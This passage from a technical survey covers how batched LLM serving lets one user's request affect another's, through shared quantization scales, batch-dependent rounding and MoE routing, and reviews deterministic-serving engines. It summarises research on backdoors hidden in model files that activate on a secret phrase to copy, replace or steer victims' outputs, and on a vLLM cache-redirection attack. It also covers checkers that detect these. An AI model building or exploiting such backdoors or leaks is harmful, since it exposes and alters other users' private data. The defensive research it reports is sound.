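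An attacker can read a neighbour more reliably by sending an input with small activations, so that the neighbour's values set the scale. In the smallest image classifier, two of ten randomly chosen attacker inputs failed because their own values dominated the scale. Inputs selected for small ranges succeeded every time.

These results show that a shared scale can reveal exact text, but they are much weaker evidence about the danger to a commercial service. The largest language model had 135 million parameters, and the experiments used a batch of two. Foerster and colleagues suggest that an attacker facing a batch of $N$ could submit $N-1$ identical requests. That would be difficult on a busy service, where strangers' requests keep joining. The attacker's copy of the model must also reproduce the service's arithmetic almost exactly. When the researchers sent one prompt 20 times to a hosted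 Llama model at temperature 0, which is supposed to give greedy decoding, the log probabilities varied.

### The effect of ordinary neighbours

A shared scale can change answers even without an attacker. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and compared their predictions for the same text under different serving conditions. In one test, they ran 8-bit integer models on a CPU with dynamic scales and changed only the other examples in the batch, keeping the batch's shape fixed. This changed some labels from GPT-2-based classifiers, more often in larger batches. Using fixed scales removed the effect.

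The shape stayed the same, so differences in how kernels handle different batch sizes can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the shared scale caused it. But the result comes from small classifiers trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how often a large language model's answers would change.

The same work reports that replacing a fixed scale with a dynamic one changed 4 of 192 labels for one kind of GPT-2 classifier. That comparison used one example at a time, so it measures the effect of the rounding method, not of other inputs in a batch.

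### Following labels through the graph

A shared scale is easier to detect than many other hidden channels because software often represents it as an explicit operation. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, by Küchler, Petrov, Grobler and Shumailov, presents the Batch Isolation Checker, a tool that looks for such operations and can prove that a graph has none. It works on models in the ONNX format, which lists every operation and the data it uses, and so is much more detailed than the diagrams people draw to explain an architecture.

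The check has three steps:

1. It gives each user's input in the batch its own label and gives constants, such as weights, a neutral label.
2. It goes through the graph and works out the labels of each operation's results from the labels of its inputs. If two numbers are added, the sum gets the labels of both. A matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each result, while an operation that only rearranges numbers moves their labels with them.
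3. It compares the labels on the outputs with those that should be there. If every number in each user's output carries only that user's label, the check has proved non-interference for that graph.

Keeping a full list of users for every number would take a lot of memory. Küchler and colleagues store only the smallest and largest labels, along with a marker for random values. If the two labels are equal, the number depends on one user. If they differ, it may depend on several, and the check doesn't need to know which. Combining two numbers means taking the smaller of their smallest labels and the larger of their largest:

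$$(a, b) \star (c, d) = (\min(a,c),\ \max(b,d)).$$

Combining any label with the neutral label, $(+\infty, -\infty)$, leaves it unchanged. In the table, A has label 1 and B has label 2.

| Number | Smallest label | Largest label |
|---|---|---|
| A's input | 1 | 1 |
| B's input | 2 | 2 |
| A's row after multiplication by the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Scale computed from both rows | 1 | 2 |
| A's row after rounding with that scale | 1 | 2 |

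Later operations can't turn the last row back into a single-user value, because the smallest label can only fall and the largest can only rise. With per-token scales, A's scale and the rounded row would both carry only label 1.

Like the theorem of Hammer and colleagues, the proof is valid only if the rules include every real dependency. Including unnecessary dependencies can only cause false alarms.

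When an operation uses a constant to select which row to read, the check can follow the label of that row. If the choice is random, the check has to assume that the model could read any row.

### What a scan of public models found

Küchler and colleagues ran the check on models from the ONNX Community collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They selected the 8-bit integer and 16-bit versions from 519 repositories with permissive licences, which gave 1,680 files. The check proved 361 files free of leakage between users and found leakage in 269, which the paper's abstract reports as "over 200 models".

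All the leakage was unintentional and came from one operation, `DynamicQuantizeLinear`, which computes a minimum and maximum over the entire tensor, including the batch dimension. This matches the survey of defaults above, which lists ONNX Runtime's dynamic quantization as using one scale per tensor.

The procedure gave neither result for the other 1,050 files. It could stop early for several reasons, such as an operation without a label rule or a tensor whose size wasn't fixed. The 269 files are a poor guide to how common the problem is in deployed services, since the researchers deliberately included 8-bit versions and did not measure how many people used each file. They also did not test how much the leakage changed any output, and they describe it as potentially difficult to exploit.

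The tool was originally built to find deliberate backdoors. Küchler and colleagues showed that someone who can edit a model file before deployment can add operations that stay inactive until a prompt begins with a secret phrase. They can then copy a victim's output to the attacker, replace the victim's output with the attacker's, or steer what the model writes. The first two attacks together added 19 operations to a model with more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Ordinary tests would probably not contain the secret phrase, but the label check finds the copying operation without it.

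### What the proof covers

In the notation of the first section, the check proves that $F$ does not depend on the contents of $x_{-i}$ when the input sizes are fixed. It covers any mixing that the graph represents as an operation, including batch statistics computed across users. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check on a 32-core cloud machine, and an operator needs to run the check only once per version.

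But each proof applies to one set of input dimensions. A backdoor could activate only for batches of a certain size, so Küchler and colleagues say operators must check every version they deploy. The proof also doesn't cover timing, and it assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, that the server forms batches and routes data correctly, and that the handling of stored state outside the graph leaks nothing.

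The assumption about translation matters for quantization because vLLM can convert an unquantized model to FP8 as it loads. If an operator checks the original graph and the engine then adds a scale for the whole tensor, the proof applies to a different program from the one that runs. The check would need a graph of the quantized model to cover that scale.

The check also cannot detect a scheduler that supplies the wrong data. The KV cache enters the graph as an input, and the check assumes that it belongs to the right user when labelling it. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known vulnerability in older versions of vLLM to replace the function that looks up a request's cache blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. Two simulated users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply greeting Alice. The attack left the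 model's operations unchanged and only gave one of them the wrong memory addresses.

To prevent this, Shi and colleagues track ownership while the service is running. They analyse each GPU kernel in advance and write a rule for how data moves through it. A trusted monitor launches the kernels and applies these rules to a record of who owns each segment of GPU memory. If a kernel working on Bob's request is about to read Alice's cache, the conflict appears in the record. The basic system reduced throughput by at most 5%, and a version that also protects data from the cloud provider reduced it by up to 10.7%. The system requires every byte of private data to have a single owner. Applied strictly, this requirement would also rule out a scale computed from two users' values.

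Neither method can detect kernel rounding that varies with the batch size. The numbers a kernel adds still come only from one user's row and the weights, so their labels and owners stay the same.

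## Rounding that changes with the size of the batch

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order often depends on how many tokens or requests the kernel is processing. A request's logits can therefore change when other people send more or fewer requests, even if no operation in the network combines two users' numbers. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets bit-identical results whatever the size and content of its batch, and many standard kernels are not.

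### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, the first step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same thing happens at the next two steps, so the total is 100. If it adds the numbers as two pairs, the first pair gives 100 and the second gives 0.8. Their sum is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

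The exact total is 101.2, so adding in pairs happens to be more accurate here, but both methods are legitimate ways to add four numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme example with eight numbers whose exact total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results.

Language models often run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Kernels usually keep their running totals at higher precision and round only at the end. This makes the errors smaller than in the example, but a small difference in the total can still change whether the result is rounded up or down.

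### How the batch determines the order

When a layer multiplies its input by its weights, it produces one row of output per token, and each number in that row is a sum of products, often thousands of them. To share this work among a GPU's cores, the usual kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each core one tile, so a single core adds all the products for a given number.

This works well if there are enough tiles. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers with tiles of 128 by 128 occupies only 64 cores, which leaves part of a modern GPU idle. A kernel may then split each sum among several cores, which add their shares separately and combine the partial totals. Engineers call this split-K, where K is the number of products in each sum.

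A kernel might split each sum in two when the batch has fewer than 64 rows. If a request needs the sum 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, rounded to three significant digits after each addition, it gets 100 when the service is busy and 101 when it is quiet, even though no other user's numbers enter the sum.

Other choices also make rounding depend on batch size. GPUs have special instructions for multiplying tiles of different sizes, and these can add products in different orders. For a batch of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use those instructions. A normalization kernel normally gives each core a whole row, but it may split rows across cores when there are fewer rows than cores.

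Attention is especially likely to need splitting. During decoding, each request adds only one new token but may have a long KV cache to read, so kernels often divide the cached keys and values among several cores. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints part of a kernel that does this. The kernel calculates the number of parts from the batch size and the average number of cache pages (fixed-size blocks of the KV cache) per request. The table applies this rule to a request with 20 pages.

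| Batch | Average pages per request | Parts in each attention sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 requests with 20 pages each | 20 | 9 |
| 8 requests with 20 pages each | 20 | 5 |
| 4 requests, of which the other three have 60 pages each | 50 | 17 |

Bao and colleagues studied kernels written by AI agents and released by the agents' developers. Of the 83 kernels that process batches of independent examples, 19 gave results that changed with the batch. Such kernels can still pass ordinary correctness tests, which accept small numerical errors.

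The standard claim that later text cannot affect earlier positions can fail in the same way. While a model reads a prompt, the rows in a matrix multiplication are the prompt's tokens. Adding text at the end increases the number of rows, which may change how the kernel adds the products for an earlier token.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Greedy decoding uses only the highest logit, so most rounding differences don't change the text. Let $g$ be the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If a change of batch moves each logit by at most $\varepsilon$, the chosen token can change only if

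$$g \le 2\varepsilon,$$

because at worst the leader falls by $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up rises by $\varepsilon$.

Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Suppose token A has a logit of 12.5 and token B has 12.4375. If A's logit falls by one step and B's rises by one step, B now has the higher logit. The model then continues from text containing B instead of A, so the rest of the answer can be very different.

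In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens. They compared batched requests with reference runs that used batch-invariant kernels, and counted only the steps up to the first difference in each answer. Across five models and three benchmarks, the batch changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%.

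They also compared the KV caches. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the stored keys and values stayed close to the reference until the first changed token, when the deviation jumped to 41 times its earlier level for keys and 44 times for values. So the errors did not build up gradually. In the four Llama and Qwen models, the alternative token was always among the top three candidates. The fifth model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, fits this account less well because the alternative was not even in the top eight in about 12% of cases.

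In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always chose the same tokens, so any difference in the batched run came from batching. With a small Qwen model in the 16-bit format float16, batching changed 62 of 32,640 predictions, all of them among the 4.3% with a gap below 0.05.

The number format makes a large difference. This table comes from a separate run of the same model on one type of GPU.

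| Format | Significant binary digits | Typical change in the gap | Predictions changed, of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.011 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.084 | 320 |

In float32, the batch still changed the logits slightly, but never enough to change a token. Float32 therefore makes different answers much rarer, but it doesn't make the kernels batch-invariant, and it needs about twice the memory.

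A low mismatch rate per token can still affect many answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a small Qwen model on school mathematics and asked it 256 questions, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The answers averaged only 119 tokens, but 53.8% of them contained at least one of the 197 mismatched tokens. If the mismatches had fallen at random among the answers, the share would have been about 54%.

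A different text may still reach the right answer. Changing the attention library, like changing the batch, changes the order of addition. When Verma (2026) switched libraries in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, 55.1% of the texts changed on 256 school mathematics questions, while accuracy was 90.2% with one library and 92.6% with the other. Accuracy is not always this stable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which batch size, number format, and the number and type of GPUs changed both the outputs and the accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

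### Tests that find no difference

A tester can easily miss this channel. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the length of the texts as well as the batch size. The table shows the share of bfloat16 predictions for which batching changed the gap at all.

| Length of each text in tokens | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 320 | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0% |
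| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More than half of the gaps changed at 384 tokens with a batch of 8. Someone who tested only texts of 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system was batch-invariant. These lengths apply to one small model on one type of GPU, and would probably be different with another kernel library.

The abrupt changes fit the explanation above that a kernel switches between a few fixed orders of addition. In another test by the same researchers, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, as one would expect if the kernel used the same order for all three. Apple hardware gave bit-identical output at shapes where NVIDIA's software gave different results. Batch dependence therefore comes from how programmers write kernels and is not an inevitable result of floating-point arithmetic.

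### The explanation by concurrent threads

Concurrency does not normally explain this variation, though engineers often blamed it. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and in an operation called an atomic add, each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on which thread finishes first, so two identical runs can give different results. But Horace He points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a language model normally uses no atomic adds when it computes an answer.

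He tested the explanation by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. Every result was identical to the last bit. If thread timing had determined the order of addition, some should have differed.

In another test, he kept the numbers fixed and changed how many rows the GPU processed together. He multiplied one row of a 2,048-row matrix by a second matrix, first alone and then with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25. Running the script again on the same machine should give the same difference, because each version of the multiplication always adds in its own fixed order.

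The difference is so large because the test uses numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. The sums can reach about a billion before positive and negative products cancel, and single-precision numbers of that size are 64 apart. The test proves that the number of rows can change a row's result, but it gives little information about the size of the error in a real model, which works with much smaller numbers.

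These tests explain how a service can be deterministic and still seem random to its users. In the notation of the first section, $F(x_i;\ x_{-i},\ b,\ s)$ always returns the same answer for the same arguments. But a user controls only $x_i$, and the batch size $b$ varies with the load on the service.

### One prompt, a thousand times

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports a test on a full model. Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

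All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions.

When the team switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The prompt, model and decoding rule stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that batch-dependent kernels caused the variation. But the test used only one prompt and one model, so it provides little evidence about how often other answers vary. Longer or more open-ended answers give the model more chances to reach a near-tie.

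This channel gives an attacker much less control than expert capacity or batch normalization. A user could raise the batch size by sending more requests, and perhaps change someone else's answer. But at each step the change can usually only swap tokens that already had nearly equal probabilities, and the attacker would not normally know when such a near-tie was coming.

### Can a neighbour's text affect the rounding?

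Horace He claims that a request's output depends on the batch size, not on leaked information. This holds for ordinary matrix multiplications in a dense model, which has no experts. The input matrix has one row per token in the batch, so changing the words changes the number of rows only if it changes the number of tokens.

The attention kernel from Bao and colleagues depends on more than the batch size. In the table above, four requests gave 9 parts in one case and 17 in another because the neighbours' conversations differed in length. A request's position in the batch can also matter. Most matrix multiplication libraries give a row the same result wherever it is, but a method called stream-K splits the sums differently for different tiles. Bao and colleagues therefore define batch invariance to cover the size of the batch, its composition and the request's position in it.

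In a mixture of experts (MoE), a neighbour's text can also affect the number of rows in a multiplication. *The qs Inequality* (2026) explains that a dense model applies the same weights to the whole batch in one large multiplication, whereas an MoE layer splits the batch into a smaller multiplication for each expert. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) writes $M_e$ for the number of rows that expert $e$ receives. The experts' weight matrices all have the same shape, so their multiplications differ in size only in $M_e$, which the router sets from the content of every token in the batch.

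Suppose 32 requests are decoding one token each, and the router sends the user's token to expert 5. If three other tokens also go there, $M_5 = 4$. If the neighbours write about something else and 20 of their tokens go there, $M_5 = 21$. A kernel that splits its sums when it has fewer than 16 rows would add the products for the user's token in a different order in the two cases, even though the batch size is 32 both times and only the neighbours' text has changed. This doesn't depend on expert capacity, so it could happen in a model that never drops tokens.

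These row counts are often small, even in large batches. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) measured a Qwen3 MoE model on a batch of 821 tokens and found that the great majority of experts' batches had fewer than 200 tokens. The reasons for changing a kernel's method are strongest when batches are small.

Whether a neighbour's text affects the rounding depends on the kernel. Engines often process all the experts in one grouped multiplication. If the kernel for that multiplication adds products in the same order whatever the value of $M_e$, the neighbours' text has no effect at this step. If the kernel chooses its instructions or splits according to $M_e$, their text can affect the rounding.

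One could test this with the text swap described in the first section, comparing the user's logits bit by bit and recording $M_e$ for each expert. The Feynman test doesn't answer the question because, although Qwen3-235B is an MoE model, every request had the same prompt and the test did not separate the batch size from the experts' row counts. The content of a neighbour's request could plausibly affect the rounding in an MoE model, but these experiments don't establish that it does. Even if it does, a user would see only the effect of a row count on the choice between a few orders of addition, which reveals very little about the neighbour's words.

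### Dense and MoE models compared

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, which described the attack on expert-choice routing, says that in models without MoE layers, the computations of one input in a batch cannot affect those of another. This is true of the function $f$ in the model diagram but not of the bits that a deployed system computes, since Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models have no experts and still chose different tokens in different batches. The paper is about one user reading another's text, and ordinary rounding matters little for that purpose. But the absence of MoE layers doesn't guarantee that a user will get the same answer regardless of who else is using the service.

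In an MoE model, routing can also amplify a small rounding difference. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a tiny change can make the router select the other expert, which applies different weights to the token. This is a reason to expect the outputs of MoE models to vary more with the batch than those of dense models.

Verma looked for such a difference. He gave one fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B, a dense model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, in five settings:

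- alone
- in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies of the same prompt
- as one of 128 mixed prompts

With greedy decoding, the dense model produced two distinct answers and the MoE model produced four. The dense model's answers first differed at token 58, and the MoE model's at token 13.

This result did not replicate. When Verma repeated the whole set of five settings five times, the dense model produced one distinct answer and the MoE model produced two. He also tested a larger dense model and an MoE model from OpenAI.

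| Model | Type | Distinct answers in the repeated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | 3.8 on average (3 to 4) |

Verma concluded only that the MoE models he tested were at least as sensitive to the batch as the dense ones. This is weak evidence about MoE models in general. The larger dense model varied as much as the Qwen MoE model, and the one clearly higher figure comes from another developer's model. The models also differ in size, and with only one prompt, each had few chances to reach a near-tie.

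The tests also do not show why the MoE models varied. Verma did not record which experts the routers selected, how close the router scores were, or how many tokens each expert received. In a separate test, he compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version with quantized weights and found that the highest-ranked expert changed in 31% of cases. This suggests the router's choices are easily disturbed, but quantizing weights changes the numbers far more than reordering a sum does.

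One of Verma's comparisons came close to testing whether the content of the other prompts in a batch affects the output. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to a prompt among 128 copies of it as among 128 mixed prompts. But Qwen3-8B is a dense model, in which the other prompts' content has no obvious way to affect the rounding, and Verma compared only the output text, not the logits.

### A fault that appeared only at certain batch sizes

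The differences described so far come from kernels that compute valid but slightly different approximations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in the company's service in August 2025 that could make results plainly wrong at some batch sizes and correct at others.

The fault was in the step that selects candidates for the next token. Claude models sample from the most probable tokens, which are slow to find when the model is spread over many chips. On Google's TPU accelerators, Anthropic used approximate top-k, an operation that finds the highest-scoring candidates quickly but may make mistakes among the least likely ones. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code into machine instructions, sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, which could omit even the most probable token. This happened only for certain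 batch sizes and model configurations.

An earlier workaround had hidden the bug in approximate top-k. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some operations ran in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, so they gave different results for which token had the highest probability. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch. Removing the workaround exposed the top-k bug.

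Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Its behavior also changed with unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before or after the faulty one and whether debugging tools were on. The company's evaluations did not catch it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

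The postmortem does not report how many requests this bug affected or which batch sizes triggered it, so outsiders cannot estimate how often one customer's traffic changed another's answer. But it is direct evidence from a large commercial service that batch size can determine whether an operation works correctly. Bounds on rounding errors do not protect against this bug, because it can drop a token from the list of candidates even when that token is far more probable than the others. Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which no longer had a large performance penalty, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

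## Serving engines that give the same bits whatever else is running

Running every request alone would stop the batch from changing a request's rounding, but it would waste most of the accelerator's capacity. Engineers have developed four ways to keep batching and still produce identical bits. They can fix the order of addition in every kernel, check fast results against a repeatable calculation, pad every batch to the same size, or fix the settings that the engine would otherwise choose based on the batch.

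These methods deal only with rounding. If a model drops tokens when an expert is full, or computes one quantization scale from several requests, other users' requests can still change the result.

Identical bits are useful for reproducible tests and for reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and a second recomputes their token probabilities to update the model. In a training run described in *Detent*, the average reward collapsed from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps after small mismatches between the two programs. In a run where the programs matched bit for bit, the reward reached 0.843. There was only one run of each kind, and researchers already knew the training recipe was unstable.

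### Fixing the order of addition in every kernel

Operations that treat each number separately normally give the same result in any batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* therefore changes only the normalization, matrix multiplication and attention kernels, which add numbers together. The normalization kernel always gives each row to a single core. This leaves some cores idle when there are fewer rows than cores, but a batch that small usually runs quickly anyway. The matrix multiplication kernel uses one tile size and never splits a sum.

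Attention over a long KV cache is too slow without splitting the cache, so an engine can keep the size of each part the same instead of the number of parts. With four cache pages per part, for example, the 20-page request in the last section would always be split into five parts, whatever other requests are running.

*Detent* reports that SGLang's deterministic mode and vLLM's batch-invariant mode each keep one conservative kernel per operation. Neither mode splits attention, and both use a single setting for the experts in an MoE model. Both also use the same tree-shaped order of addition for every all-reduce, the operation that adds up partial results when several GPUs share a model. Engines normally choose an all-reduce method by the amount of data, which depends on the batch.

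*LLM-42* measured the slowdown on NVIDIA H100 PCIe GPUs. For one of the matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B, the standard library reached 527 trillion operations per second and the Thinking Machines kernel reached 194 trillion, 63% less. The slower kernel also lacked some newer hardware optimizations, so batch invariance explains only part of the gap. Across eight offline workloads, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%.

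The loss can be larger when only one user needs the guarantee. The engine generated 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. If the eleventh request asked for deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels, which slowed the other ten requests but didn't make their answers wrong. Throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second, which *LLM-42* reports as a 56% loss.

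SGLang's mode also doesn't always keep its guarantee that a request with a fixed random seed will produce the same sampled text every time. The tests in *Detent* found that the guarantee held when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling. But the request's output changed in all 20 tests where one neighbour used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens. Batch-invariant kernels can't guarantee the same output if the code that picks the next token still depends on the batch.

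### Position invariance

A kernel is position-invariant if a request gets the same bits in any row of the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Batch invariance is stronger because it also requires the same bits when the batch size changes. The earlier sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, rounded to three digits at each step, illustrates the difference. It comes to 100 when added from left to right and 101 when added in pairs.

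| How the kernel adds | Row 1 of 4 | Row 4 of 4 | Row 1 of 64 | Position-invariant? | Batch-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left to right | 100 | 100 | 100 | yes | yes |
| In pairs if there are fewer than 64 rows, otherwise left to right | 101 | 101 | 100 | yes | no |
| In pairs for the last row, otherwise left to right | 100 | 101 | 100 | no | no |

Many fast kernels behave like the one in the second row. *LLM-42* lists the standard matrix multiplication and normalization kernels as position-invariant but not batch-invariant. An engine can keep using them if it controls the batch size.

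Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, define the property formally. If $K_n$ is a kernel that processes $n$ rows and $\pi$ is any reordering of them, then

$$K_n(\pi X) = \pi K_n(X).$$

In other words, shuffling the input rows only shuffles the output rows. Batch normalization and a shared quantization scale also satisfy this equation, although both let one request's numbers affect another's. Position invariance therefore guarantees non-interference only under the further assumption, which Zhao and colleagues state explicitly, that no request's computation uses another request's values.

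### Decoding fast and checking afterwards

LLM-42, a system from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the batch vary but checks the tokens before the user sees them. *LLM-42* describes the procedure for a request that needs deterministic output:

1. The engine processes the prompt without mixing in other users' prompts, which gives a repeatable first token.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch is running, and holds them back.
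3. It runs the model over those tokens again in a single pass that always has the same size, adding dummy tokens if necessary.
4. It releases the tokens up to the first disagreement, followed by the checking pass's own choice for the next position, and discards the rest.

If fast decoding produces A, B, C and the checking pass gives D instead of B, the user receives A and D, and decoding continues from there. Each check therefore adds at least one token. The check also overwrites the checked tokens' keys and values in the KV cache, because slight numerical differences there could change a later token even when the text so far is identical.

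LLM-42 checks short stretches of text from several requests together, because one short stretch gives the GPU too little work and a long one causes more recomputation when a mismatch occurs. With Llama-3.1-8B, recomputation was 6.81% for stretches of 32 tokens and 46.41% for stretches of 256.

LLM-42's main advantage is that most of its overhead depends on how many requests need the guarantee. In the test with eleven requests, it generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode. Requests without the guarantee can still be affected by others in the batch, and in the current prototype they also have to pause during each check.

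Published results conflict on how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs determinism. Its developers found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% slower in the other. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. *Detent* adapts LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and reports that its median latency was 3.9 to 5.1 times that of the paper's own system.

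Part of the disagreement comes from differences in software versions. SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in that newer version as in the older one that LLM-42 was built on, so a percentage measured against that mode in January 2026 can't be compared with one measured later. Each team was also comparing its own system with its competitors'.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of fast tokens that LLM-42 had to reject. It was 24.25% for Qwen3-32B, a dense model, and 45.41% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model of similar size. They offer routing as a plausible explanation for the difference. This is somewhat better evidence than Verma's single-prompt tests that MoE models are more sensitive to the batch, but it covers only two models of that size. The figures are also not mismatch rates, because LLM-42 rejects every token that follows a wrong one in the same stretch.

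### Padding every step to the same shape

CoRun, from Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University, needs no checking because it controls how many rows its kernels receive. It processes each prompt alone, so the number of rows depends only on that prompt. For decoding, it always runs the maximum number of rows, such as 256, and fills unused rows with dummy tokens. Position-invariant kernels give a request the same bits whichever row it occupies and however many other requests are active.

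Two common operations are not position-invariant: attention that splits the KV cache, and an all-reduce that passes partial sums around a ring of GPUs. CoRun turns off splitting during decoding and uses an all-reduce with a fixed order. It also attaches the random-number generator to the request instead of the row, so sampling doesn't change when the request moves to another row.

Zhao and colleagues prove the guarantee one token at a time. Two runs of the same request start with identical stored values because each run processes the prompt alone. If the stored values are identical before a decoding step, the fixed shape gives identical logits, and the same random number selects the same token. The stored values are therefore also identical before the next step.

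In an MoE model, padding fixes the total number of rows but not how many each expert receives. According to *Detent*, however, the expert kernel's settings in these engines normally depend on the total number of tokens in the batch, which padding keeps constant.

The tests used vLLM 0.25.0 with three large open models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3). CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In one example with 32 requests, a decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds in standard vLLM, 88.4 in the batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun.

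CoRun works much less well on a quiet service. With only one active request, it was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once CoRun padded to more than 64 rows. Processing prompts one at a time also causes delays. When 256 requests arrived together in a test, the engine spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts without decoding. Zhao and colleagues recommend CoRun for large offline jobs, such as model evaluation, and LLM-42 for services with changing traffic.

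### Fixing the choice of kernel

The kernel in the second row of the earlier table switches between two ways of adding. Each is batch-invariant, and only the choice between them depends on the batch. An engineer could replace the test for 64 rows with a constant, so that the kernel always adds in pairs and returns 101. *Detent* applies this idea to the whole engine. It states that if every kernel is batch-invariant once its settings are fixed, and the choice of kernels and settings doesn't depend on the batch, then the output doesn't either.

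The hard part is finding everything that influences the choice. Engineers first write the engine's selection rules as a program. Detent then converts the program into a graph of dependencies, including those where one value decides which branch runs. It looks for the smallest set of values to fix so that no path leads from the batch to a choice. For the attention kernels of Llama-3.1-70B, the graph contains 8,076 values, and fixing three of them is enough. This method applies the path argument from the first section to engine code that the model diagram leaves out.

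Engineers can't tell which kernels give the same bits just by reading the code. In one model, two tile widths for attention gave different bits in 31 of 32 log probabilities. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 settings for the expert kernel all gave the same bits as the setting in SGLang's deterministic mode.

Several constants may be valid, so Detent measures which are fastest for the traffic an operator expects. The measurement typically took 10 to 20 minutes per workload. The main tests ran Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs, in both vLLM and SGLang. Averaged over the loads in each workload, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the standard engine, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

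The upper end of that range exaggerates the difference between the kernels. Detent's largest leads over the existing modes came from runs where requests arrived faster than the slower engine could process them, so its queue kept growing. When the researchers set the load to what each engine could handle, the existing modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent on two workloads.

Detent also depends on a good forecast of the traffic. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, processing long documents took up to 4.17 times as long with constants tuned for short chats as with constants tuned for long documents. The median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds.

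### What the guarantees cover

The table shows where the published tests support each guarantee. The entry for the existing modes comes from the main tests in *Detent*.

| Method | Models tested for identical output | GPUs | Can requests reuse cached prompt text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | yes |
| *LLM-42* | Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen models | 1 to 4 | no |
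| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | a fixed number | not addressed in the proof |
| *Detent* | dense and MoE models, including Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma | 1 to 8 | yes |

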